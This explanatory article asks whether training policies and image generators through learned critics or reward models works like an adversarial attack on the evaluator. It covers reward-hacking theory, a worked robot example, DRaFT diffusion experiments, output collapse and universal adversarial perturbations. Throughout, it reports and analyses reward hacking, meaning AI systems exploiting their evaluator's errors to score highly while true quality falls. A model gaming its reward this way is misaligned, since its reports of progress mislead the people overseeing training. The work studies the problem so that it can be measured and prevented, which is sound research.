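# Does training a policy through a learned critic amount to an adversarial attack on it? Where the comparison fails

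## Why is training through a critic compared to making adversarial examples?

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a neural network, called the policy. The policy takes in a description of a situation (the state) and outputs an action, such as torques for a robot's joints, an image, or a paragraph of text. Each round of training slightly adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns states into actions, to favour actions that receive more reward.

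In many systems, the policy learns from a score given by a second network, called an evaluator here. A critic is an evaluator that predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s, usually written Q(s, a). The reward itself comes from outside the critic, such as from a game's score or a physics simulator. A reward model replaces that outside source. Engineers fit it to judgements, usually human ones, of which outputs are better, and then use its score as the reward. A critic's errors can be found by comparing its predictions with the real reward if the policy keeps acting, whereas finding a reward model's errors requires someone to judge the new outputs.

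Critics and reward models are both approximations, so a policy trained to raise their scores may learn to exploit their errors. An exploit is an output that the evaluator scores much higher than its true worth. The wider term is reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define it as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that pick their actions partly at random), an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. So for almost any evaluator, some change to a policy would raise its score while lowering the true reward. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily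 find such a change, but it sometimes does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points to language models whose text scored very highly under a learned reward function and badly with human raters, and *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes reward hacking in image generators.

An adversarial example is an input optimised so that a fixed network gives a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term in the study of image classifiers, after showing that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a classifier correctly identifies a panda in a photograph. Changing the pixels slightly, in the right pattern, makes the classifier give a wrong name,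 although the two pictures look identical to a person.

In this comparison, the evaluator is the network under attack and the policy's training is the attack. (The field also uses "adversarial attack" for tampering with what a finished policy sees, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017).) *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and warned that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may have pathologically high values along at least one dimension. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats exploiting the evaluator as part of the training objective wherever the evaluator provides the training signal. Nobody has to intend the attack, and the paper adds that the adversary may be a "relatively stupid optimization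 process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights).

### Two steps along one gradient

A trained network is a differentiable function, so software can compute how its output would respond to a small change in each coordinate of the input. The list of those rates of change is the gradient with respect to the input. Write S(x) for whatever number the attacker wants to raise, such as a classifier's error on a given picture. The attacker leaves the network's weights alone and repeats

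x ← x + η ∇ₓS(x)

where η is a small step size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step and kept only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so that every pixel moves by the same small amount ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists a variant that uses the raw gradient. The many-step version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returns the image after each step to a set of allowed changes around the original.

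Goodfellow and colleagues explain why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is linear in its n inputs, with weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while each change stays small. With ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the single-step attack drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, with a typical effect of about εm√n if all weights are equally large. On an image of 10,000 pixels, the gradient step therefore changes the score roughly a hundred times as much as a random one.

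This recipe also works on networks that aren't classifiers. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies design problems, such as protein sequences and robot bodies, in which a network learns from past experiments to predict how good a design is. A common method then repeats the step written above to raise the prediction, but it tends to end at poor or even invalid designs that "fool" the network into predicting a high value. To counter this, the paper uses the technique for generating adversarial examples. It runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from known designs to find inputs that the network overrates, and trains the network to score them lower. It finds the final design with the same ascent and the same number of steps, which shows how close searching for a good design is to searching for an adversarial example.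 *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) calls the overrated designs "adversarially optimized inputs".

A policy puts one more layer between the gradient and the output. Let a = μ(s; θ) be the action that a deterministic policy with weights θ gives in state s. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights has a simple form, the deterministic policy gradient. With a learned critic standing in for the true value, the update is

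θ ← θ + α (∂a/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s, a)

averaged over the states that the policy visits, with α as the step size. The factor ∇ₐQ is the attacker's gradient: it gives the direction in which to change the output for a higher score. The factor ∂a/∂θ records how each weight moves the output, and turns the wish for a different action into a change of weights.

For a single state and a small step, updating the weights shifts the action by about α JJᵀ∇ₐQ, where J is ∂a/∂θ, whereas an attacker would shift it by η∇ₐQ. Apart from step size, the policy's step is therefore the attacker's step multiplied by JJᵀ, a matrix that depends only on the policy. If the weights were the action itself, JJᵀ would be the identity and the two procedures would be the same. In a real network, JJᵀ stretches the step in some directions, shrinks it in others and may remove it entirely in a few. Because JJᵀ is positive semidefinite,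 it never reverses the step, so a small enough step does not lower the critic's score in that state.

The same construction covers policies with randomness. In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues write the action as a deterministic function of the state and a separately drawn noise value, for instance a mean plus a spread times the noise, and differentiate through that function. Updates that differentiate the score through the output in this way are called pathwise gradients, the term Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) use in their survey, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*.

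### Learning from sampled outputs

A policy can also learn from an evaluator without differentiating it. The score-function gradient draws an output a from the policy's distribution π, looks up its score, and changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α S(a) ∇θ log π(a | s)

which raises the probability of outputs in proportion to how well they scored. The method also goes by the names REINFORCE and likelihood ratio, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes. It works for discrete outputs as well as continuous ones, at the price of estimates that can have high variance (*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) gives the current statement). Discreteness matters for language models, since nobody can shift a word by a hundredth. PPO, a standard algorithm for tuning them, belongs to this family, according to Voelcker,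 Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*.

Much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from such samplers, which fit the comparison less exactly. In the literature on attacks, they correspond to what Mądry and colleagues call a "zero order" attacker, who can try inputs on the network but has no access to its gradients. Still, for a fixed, differentiable evaluator and continuous outputs, the pathwise and score-function updates have the same average. Silver and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning: as the randomness in a policy shrinks to zero, the stochastic policy gradient converges to the deterministic one. Findings about where the training objective peaks should therefore carry over from samplers to pathwise training, but findings about how many steps an exploit takes, or which exploit appears first, may not. A sampler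 can also use the reward it actually receives instead of an evaluator, which leaves no learned score to exploit.

Voelcker and colleagues compared four learners on a two-dimensional test function. One used score-function updates, and the other three used pathwise updates through the true function, an accurate learned copy and an inaccurate learned copy, respectively. The score-function learner followed an erratic path, while all three pathwise learners, including the one with the inaccurate copy, moved with far less variance. Steady movement therefore doesn't show that the critic is accurate, and the paper concludes that pathwise updates need either the true gradient or a strong learned substitute.

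### A critic with an error in it

Suppose a robot controls two numbers, the force of a push, a₁, and a twist of the wrist, a₂. The task calls for a push of 1 and no twist, so the true value of an action is

V(a) = −(a₁ − 1)² − a₂²

The critic has learned from data in which the wrist hardly moved, and it carries an error of 3a₂ that those data barely reveal:

Q(a) = V(a) + 3a₂

If the policy's weights are the two numbers themselves, its update is identical to the attacker's. At the starting point, (0, 0), the gradient of Q is (2, 3). The 2 comes from the true value and the 3 comes entirely from the error, but the update uses only the combined gradient, which doesn't show where either number came from. With a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

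| Steps | Action (a₁, a₂) | Critic's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.17 | −0.73 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.54) | 0.92 | −0.70 |
| 5 | (0.67, 1.01) | 1.90 | −1.12 |
| Limit | (1, 1.5) | 2.25 | −2.25 |

The critic's score, Q, rises at every step. The true value, V, improves for the first two steps because the push was wrong and training corrects it. From the third step on, the updates that raise Q lower V, and by the fifth step the policy does worse than it did untrained. Silver and colleagues warn that, in general, an update through an approximate critic need not follow the true gradient, or even be in a direction of improvement.

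Sampling actions does not change where this policy drifts on average. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both numbers and learns by the score-function gradient, its expected score is Q at the mean action minus 2σ². Because 2σ² is constant, the slope is unchanged.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The example behaves like an attack because it copies the conditions of one. Practical training departs from those conditions in several respects.

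An adversarial attacker targets a network with fixed weights, whereas engineers usually refit a critic throughout training on data that the changing policy produces. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that new data can correct accidental overestimates, but that errors build up when the policy learns from a closed dataset. Freezing the evaluator gives the policy a fixed target, like the attacker's. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces an experiment in which a new agent learned Atari games from a frozen reward model. Its score under the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. The agent reached the exploit by trial and error, because a game emulator passes no gradient back to the player. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a fixed target but doesn't test the pathwise update.

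An attacker can also change every input coordinate freely. The sign attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, picks a direction for each pixel and shifts all of them at once. A policy can make only the changes its weights allow (the filtering by JJᵀ), and a policy with limited capacity may be unable to produce the required pattern at all. When the evaluator looks at the results of actions, the environment also constrains the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that an agent might not be able to synthesise arbitrary inputs and would have to produce the adversarial observations in its environment.

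Then there is the separate optimisation of each input. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues the attacker finds the worst change for one picture, then the worst change for the next, and the average over pictures comes last. Policy training takes the average first and looks for one set of weights that does well on it. In symbols,

max over θ of E[Q(s, μ(s; θ))] ≤ E[max over a of Q(s, a)]

where E is the average over a given collection of states. The left side is the best a policy can do and the right side is what an attacker gets by treating every state on its own. The gap between them depends on how flexible the policy is. A weight change that exploits the critic in one state also moves the actions in others, possibly for the worse.

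The attack delivers a single output point. If the evaluator's error is a narrow spike, the attacker need only land on it once. A stochastic policy spreads its outputs over a region and collects the average score there, so a spike narrower than the spread counts for less. (The error 3a₂ in the example is a slope with no spike in it, which is why noise made no difference.)

Plain gradient ascent on a score carries no penalty for unusual inputs. Much practical training adds one based on the KL divergence from a reference model, which is the policy as it stood before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Image attacks also limit the allowed changes, but they do so to keep the altered panda looking like a panda, which guarantees that the new label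 is wrong. Policy training has no such guarantee, so a high score far from the reference model might be an exploit or a real discovery, and only measuring the output's true worth can show which.

Finally, the attack runs until it converges. In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around each of several images and increased the loss from each point until it levelled off. By contrast, engineers stop policy training when the budget runs out or an independent measure stops improving. In the robot example, stopping after two steps would have kept the gain and avoided most of the harm.

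These departures tend to occur together, which makes successes hard to interpret. Voelcker and colleagues trained policies on 31 simulated robot tasks using pathwise gradients through a learned critic. About four runs in five reached a high level of performance and stayed there, roughly 40 percentage points more than with PPO. So training through a critic does not ordinarily end with the policy exploiting the critic's errors. But their method refits the critic on every new batch of data, keeps the policy random, and limits the KL divergence of each update, and the overall result does not show which of these is responsible. Their KL limit also applies to the distance from the previous policy, not from a reference model, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

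### Block, cap and delay

The word "helps" is too vague, because a feature can help for a thousand steps but not for a million. Three words distinguish these cases, and the robot's critic can provide an example of each.

A feature blocks an exploit if it stops the training objective from favouring that exploit, however long training runs. For example, refitting the critic on actions with plenty of wrist movement removes the error 3a₂, so the highest score is at (1, 0), the best action.

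A feature caps exploitation if the objective still favours moving towards the exploit but limits how far the policy goes. For example, subtracting a penalty of a₁² + a₂² for distance from the starting point makes training settle permanently at (0.5, 0.75), where the true value is −0.81. That is better than the untrained policy's −1, but the penalty halves both the useful push and the harmful twist.

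A feature delays exploitation if training still ends at the exploit but takes more steps to get there. With the step size cut to 0.01, for example, the true value peaks after about eighteen steps instead of two, then falls to the same −2.25.

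## Do the exploits that trained policies find look like adversarial examples?

Image generators make this question easy to study, since anyone can look at the images they learn to produce. Most of the relevant experiments use diffusion models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adds noise to real images and teaches a network to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it reaches a new image that fits a text prompt.

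The main case is DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) applied to the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. The work is early and the generator is old, but it shows the pathwise update with few of the usual safeguards. The evaluator stays frozen, and the standard version has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, apart from a mild pull of the weights towards their starting values.

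### How DRaFT changes the generator

For each training image, DRaFT samples a prompt c and starting noise, runs 50 denoising steps, and passes the finished image x to an evaluator, which returns a score r(x, c). The sampler adds no noise during these steps, so the image is a deterministic function of the prompt, the starting noise and the weights θ. The update is therefore the deterministic policy gradient, with the prompt and starting noise as the state, the image as the action, and r in place of the critic.

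Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only the small set of weights in B and A. The inner dimension of B and A was 8 in the smaller experiments.

The full derivative of the image with respect to the weights runs back through all 50 denoising steps. A variant, DRaFT-K, differentiates only through the last K steps and treats the partly denoised image before them as fixed. This saves computation and raises scores further. On the benchmark for Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of generated images, the untrained generator scored 0.270. Training through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, and training through only the last step raised it to 0.347. Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as K grows, which probably explains the difference.

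Truncation makes the process slightly less like an adversarial attack, because even a very small step along only part of the derivative can lower the score. The one-step gradient was almost at right angles to the gradients for K above 30, yet following it still led to a higher score.

### A generator trained to fool a classifier

Clark and colleagues also deliberately used DRaFT as an attack. They prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and rewarded it according to the log probability of "cat" under ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the generator's low-rank weights. Training took 2,000 updates of four images each, according to the settings the paper lists for its smaller experiments.

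The resulting animals mostly kept the shapes the prompts called for but took on cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues connect this with ImageNet classifiers' known bias toward texture over shape. The evidence is qualitative. The paper includes sample images but no success rate, human judgements of which animal each image shows, or comparison with an ordinary pixel attack on the same classifier.

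These images are adversarial examples by the usual definition if a mouse with a cat's coat still counts as a mouse. But they look nothing like the altered panda, because DRaFT's objective doesn't include an original picture or limit the changes. A policy can change the whole image if that raises the score, so its exploits can be plainly visible.

Texture also suits this kind of training, while pixel noise may not. DRaFT has to find one change to the weights that raises the score across many prompts and noise samples. How much this restricts the generator depends on its capacity, but a texture such as fur can be added to any animal. In a separate run with HPSv2 as the reward, a generator trained on only 45 animal prompts also applied its new style to quite different subjects, which suggests that it had learned a style rather than tricks for particular pictures.

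The cat experiment shows that the procedure can produce adversarial examples, but it is limited evidence about ordinary training because it rewarded a wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards something people want, and the evaluator's errors are a by-product.

### Could there be an invisible part as well?

A visibly over-coloured image might also contain a pattern, too faint to see, that adds to its score. The cat experiment did not test for this.

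The closest measurement comes from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, who explicitly treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. They define the sharpness of a reward model as the average of

r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than a radius ρ

and estimate it by taking one gradient step downhill from each generated image. A large value means that a small change to the image would destroy much of its score. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness alongside two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, which stood in for human opinion. As sharpness rose, the other scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

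Many things change together during training, so these correlations alone don't show that sharpness causes the damage. Kim and Sim's test of a remedy is better evidence. They replaced each image's score with an estimate of the lowest score among nearby images, and applied the same idea to small changes in the generator's weights. Ordinary training had raised the reward it optimised while other scorers' ratings and visible quality declined. With the flattened reward, all the scorers they tracked improved. This suggests that some of what the generator had exploited was fine-grained, as in a classical attack.

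Flattening cannot remove every error. Suppose the evaluator scores saturated colours too highly, and its score rises linearly with saturation. If the gradient is g, the lowest score within radius ρ is r(x) − ρ‖g‖. This subtracts the same amount everywhere, so the direction of training does not change. The method can therefore act on errors where the slope of the score changes within the radius, but a broad preference for saturated colours remains.

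### Collapse is a different failure

In DRaFT's best-known failure, Clark and colleagues trained an image generator on the names of 45 common animals, using an evaluator that rates how attractive an image is from 1 to 10. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator kept producing nearly the same high-scoring image. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, did not prevent this when added to the evaluator, even at a rate of 95%. A bonus for differences between images restored some variety, but it lowered the scores and made the images look overly stylised.

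Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and blame deficiencies in the reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, disagree. They argue that the objective itself produces the collapse, whatever the reward. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x for a given prompt. Training maximises the expected reward,

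Σ p(x) r(x, c)

which is a weighted average of scores. An average cannot exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest score only if every image with positive probability attains it. If a single image scores highest, the best distribution produces that image every time.

The argument doesn't depend on errors in r, so it holds for a perfect reward too. Suppose two pictures of a raccoon have true values of 0.80 and 0.79, and the evaluator scores both correctly. A policy that produces the first with probability p and the second otherwise gets an average score of 0.79 + 0.01p, which is highest at p = 1. A difference that no user would care about is enough to eliminate the second picture. But if several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good, so the objective allows variety among them without favouring it.

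This proof establishes collapse, although Jena and colleagues present it as showing that reward hacking is inevitable. With a perfect reward, the generator in the raccoon case always delivers the best picture, and nothing is overrated. True reward rises along with the proxy, so there is no hacking by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Collapse is a property of the whole distribution of outputs, whereas exploitation is a property of single outputs. A generator can also exploit without collapsing, for example by producing a wide variety of pictures that are all too bright.

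Jena and colleagues could reply that people who ask for a picture four times usually want four different pictures, and that no score for single pictures can capture that preference. The average score would then be an imperfect proxy for what users want, and collapse would count as hacking. Even so, collapse would need a different remedy, because correcting the evaluator's judgement of every individual picture would remove the exploits but not the collapse.

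The same reasoning explains the dropout result. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the evaluator, but the score averaged over all those random choices is still a fixed function of the image, with its own highest point. Dropout might have removed a particular exploit, but it could not have prevented collapse, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether noise in an evaluator protects against exploitation.

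The proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution, and it shows where the objective peaks but not whether training gets there. Jena and colleagues therefore trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a larger model, SDXL, on PickScore and HPSv2, using DRaFT with gradients through the last step only. Diversity fell severely even though they trained only low-rank weights. They then added a KL penalty with strengths from 0.1 to 50, and its effect depended heavily on the generator. At a strength of 10, SDXL gave high-quality images but Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1, broke down. Each setting required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

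Jena and colleagues found a better compromise by switching between the two models during generation. Early denoising steps settle the overall composition and later ones fill in detail, so the early steps used mainly the untrained model and the later steps mainly the trained one. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the results to those of plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. However, participants saw nine images at a time, so their votes on quality may partly reflect boredom with similar pictures.

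Evidence of exploitation has to come from measures that apply to one image at a time. Jena and colleagues found that their DRaFT models consistently scored below the untrained generator on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches its text, and that the images looked cartoonish even when the prompt called for a photo. Clark and colleagues' most efficient variant raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354 when it trained on HPSv2, but only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain, when it trained on PickScore, another model of human preference. Some of that difference reflects the different judgements the two models learned from, rather than exploitation. But both models started from the same pretrained network, so even the shared gain may contain shared errors.

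Another of DRaFT's failures fits neither group. Clark and colleagues rewarded images for losing as much as possible under JPEG compression. When pushed too far, this produced strong fine texture and lost content, including an octopus with more than eight arms. The reward was an exact calculation, so the failure didn't come from a network's error. The images were as hard to compress as their scores implied, and the problem was the choice of goal.

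### What the artefacts of newer generators look like

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic classification in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on several rewards in turn. They sampled images and did not differentiate the evaluator, so faults may appear at a different speed and in a different order in pathwise training.

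HPSv2 led to over-saturated pictures in which objects matched the prompt less closely. Rewards for showing the requested objects led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The colour effect does carry over, because Clark and colleagues had seen HPSv2 push DRaFT towards more colourful and less photographic images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports recurring styles and colours under preference rewards, and missing backgrounds and repeated structures under rewards that check the image's content.

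To find out why structural errors are so common, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artefacts, and recorded which image each evaluator scored higher. The test involves no training, so its results apply whichever kind of update an engineer uses.

| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
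| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward (built for this purpose) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did barely better than chance, and the object detector usually couldn't separate the two images at all. In a classical attack, the attacker follows a gradient towards the wrong answer. An evaluator whose score doesn't change when a figure has a third arm doesn't reward the generator for adding one, but it also doesn't penalize damage to the anatomy caused by some other change, such as making the scene brighter or simpler. Many of these distortions may therefore be side effects. The Aesthetic Score is more worrying, since it rated the flawed image higher in 58% of pairs.

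The harm also depends on the generator. On a benchmark where GPT-4o judged the images, training on HPSv2 raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45, so the gains outweighed the artefacts. The larger model's realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47, while its aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65.

Several papers describe such faults in the language of attacks. *GARDO* (2025) calls extreme saturation and visual noise "adversarial solutions". *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) claims that passing reward gradients back through the generator makes reward hacking worse. This is plausible, but DRaFT, which uses such gradients, raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a score-function method. After equal numbers of steps, it will therefore have moved much further towards any exploit. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal reward.

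*Explore or Converge?* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which applying the same reward across successive denoising steps encourages repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns. This may well worsen the problem, but it cannot be necessary for collapse, because Jena and colleagues differentiated through a single step and their generators still collapsed.

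## Does a generator's limited capacity keep it from reaching exploits?

Training cannot reach an exploit that no setting of the generator's weights can produce. If most exploits are like this, a small generator, or a large one with few trainable weights, would be fairly safe. Whether they are depends on how the effect of a weight change spreads across outputs.

### How one update changes every output

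Suppose a policy trains on a collection of states. Write J(s) for the derivative of its output in state s with respect to the weights, and g(s) for the evaluator's gradient with respect to that output. The pathwise update adds one term for each state s′:

Δθ = α Σ J(s′)ᵀ g(s′)

(Dividing by the number of states gives the average used earlier, which only rescales α.) For a small step, a weight change Δθ moves the output in state s by J(s)Δθ, so

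Δa(s) = α Σ J(s) J(s′)ᵀ g(s′)

The term with s′ = s is the filtered attack step, JJᵀg, and the other terms come from other states. The matrix J(s)J(s′)ᵀ measures how much the weights that control the output in s also control the output in s′. If no weight affects both outputs, the matrix is zero and each output moves separately, as in an attack. At the other extreme, the policy's only weights are a single shift that it adds to every action, so J(s) is the identity everywhere and every output moves by the same amount, α Σ g(s′).

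Real networks lie between these extremes. In DRaFT, Clark and colleagues differentiated only the last denoising step, but training still changed what the generator did at earlier steps because all the steps share the same weights.

Training can therefore move an output only in directions that J(s) can produce. Suppose an output has 1,000 coordinates, but the weights can move it in only 10 independent directions, chosen at random. Projecting the evaluator's gradient onto those directions keeps, on average, 10/1,000 of its squared length, or about √(10/1,000) = 0.1 of its length. For a step of a given size, the policy then raises the score about a tenth as much as an attacker could.

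Limited capacity would severely weaken an attacker who may make only tiny changes. Ordinary policy training doesn't limit the size of changes, so if the gradient of the evaluator's error is ten times smaller, the policy can move ten times as far to reach the same error, provided the error keeps rising in that direction. Limited capacity also shrinks the gradient of the true value by the same factor on average, so it slows useful learning just as much.

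A restriction protects the policy when it happens to exclude the direction in which the critic is wrong. If the robot from the earlier example cannot twist its wrist, training ends at (1, 0), the best action. If a mechanical linkage instead forces the twist to equal the push, training ends at (1.25, 1.25), where the true value is −1.63. That is better than the −2.25 reached without the linkage but worse than the untrained policy's −1, so the linkage limits the exploitation without preventing it. To choose a restriction that prevents it, engineers would need to know where the critic's error lies.

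Summing over states also makes the slopes of the evaluator's errors mostly cancel in any weights those states share, if the slopes point in unrelated directions in different states. Over N states, the total of such slopes grows like √N, while the total for an error with the same slope in every state grows like N.

| States | Total from a shared slope of 0.1 | Typical total from unrelated slopes of 1 |
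|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Small batches don't change this much, because successive updates also add up. The cat-texture run lasted 2,000 updates of four images each, which would give totals of 800 and about 89 if the slopes stayed constant.

Shared weights therefore filter out some of the evaluator's errors. This is probably one reason why training through a critic often works even though an attacker could fool the same critic in almost any single state. But the filter keeps systematic mistakes as well as real improvements, because both are shared across many states. The critic's error of 3a₂ would not be filtered out if the wrist had hardly moved in any of the states the critic learned from.

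### One pattern that fools a classifier on most images

Shared errors are common in image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that changes a classifier's answer when added to almost any image. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the allowed size. The pattern plays the same role as the policy whose only weights are one shared shift.

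Each pattern was built from 10,000 ImageNet training images, could change a pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and was tested on 50,000 other images. For each of six networks, a single, barely visible pattern changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of the new images.

Random noise does far worse. With a limit on the pattern's overall length instead, a universal pattern fooled the network CaffeNet on 85% of images, while a random pattern of the same length fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that if different images' weak directions were unrelated, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as the random noise needed to fool a typical image, which is at least ten times longer than the one they found.

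They then measured how much the weak directions overlap across images. They computed the smallest fooling change for each of many images and extracted the 100 directions that best summarised those changes. A random combination of these directions fooled the network on 38% of new images. For an image with 100,000 pixel values, 100 directions chosen at random would capture only about 3% of a gradient's length. So a generator that can move in very few directions can still reach exploits if those directions are among the weak ones.

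The overlap probably comes from the layers that process every image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a method that builds universal patterns from the derivatives of a classifier's internal layers and needs only a few images.

Finding a shared weakness also takes little data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a pattern from 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and it fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. They also built five patterns by processing the images in different orders, and these were nearly at right angles to one another. A generator that cannot produce one such pattern may therefore be able to produce another. When they retrained one classifier on images carrying such patterns, a newly computed pattern still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%.

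These figures overstate the danger to a policy in one respect. A policy has to raise one particular score, whereas a pattern succeeds if it changes the label to any other. Most of the patterns push images towards a few labels that the classifier assigns readily.

### Networks trained to output attacks

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues tested that harder case in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They trained a generator to produce patterns that make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They kept the classifier frozen and passed its gradient back into the generator's weights, which is the pathwise update.

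Poursaeed and colleagues tested two versions of a generator against the classifier Inception-v3, with the same limit on pixel changes. One version always received the same random input, so it could learn only a single pattern for all images. The other received the image and could tailor the pattern to it. The single pattern produced the target label on 52.0% of images and the tailored patterns on 89.1%, averaged over ten randomly chosen target labels. Using one pattern for every image is about as tight a restriction as a generator can have, yet it reduced the attack's success rate by less than half.

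Like the cat textures, the single patterns contained visible features of the target class, which shared weights can easily learn to add everywhere.

Tailoring the pattern to each image didn't always help. When any wrong label counted as a success, a single fixed pattern fooled the classifier VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, against 80.8% for tailored ones. A generator that takes the image as input could in principle ignore it and output a good fixed pattern, so the shortfall probably reflects how well training went.

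Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, compared attack networks of very different sizes, all trained through a frozen ImageNet classifier, Inception ResNet v2, with an extra penalty for changing the original image. Some networks rebuilt the whole image, while others added a pattern to it. Each design was trained to target four labels in turn (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra) and received 6,400 updates of 20 images each.

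| Design | Trainable weights | Output | Success across the four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | Whole image | 83–92% |
| Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | Whole image | 61–91% |
| Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | Whole image | 57–87% |
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | Added pattern | 0–66% |
| Conv-FC | 233.7 million | Added pattern | 0–86% |

The smallest network did best, but it had a head start because it began with a copy of the classifier's own early layers. All the designs also used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. The table therefore shows that an attack network can be small, but not that small networks make better attackers. Baluja and Fischer add that training one took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier. A lack of weights can hardly explain why the network with 233.7 million weights never produced the volcano label,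 which the smallest design reached on 88% of images when it rebuilt the whole picture.

The networks that added a pattern also received the image as input, so they could have tailored the pattern to each image, but they mostly reused nearly the same one. The sum over states would predict this, since shared errors build up fastest in shared weights. Another explanation, from Baluja and Fischer, is that a pattern near the edge of the picture disturbs the classifier's other outputs less, and their objective penalised such disturbance.

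In their experiments on handwritten digits, the penalty on how far the output could move affected success more than the network's design did. At any given penalty, three designs differed in average success by at most about 7 percentage points, while cutting the penalty to a tenth raised every design's success by 25 to 27 points.

All of these attack networks learned by differentiating the evaluator. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a score-function gradient could train them from the classifier's outputs alone, but they leave that to future work. A sampler using the same generator could reach the same outputs, so the finding that small networks can represent attacks should carry over, though the sampler may not learn them as quickly.

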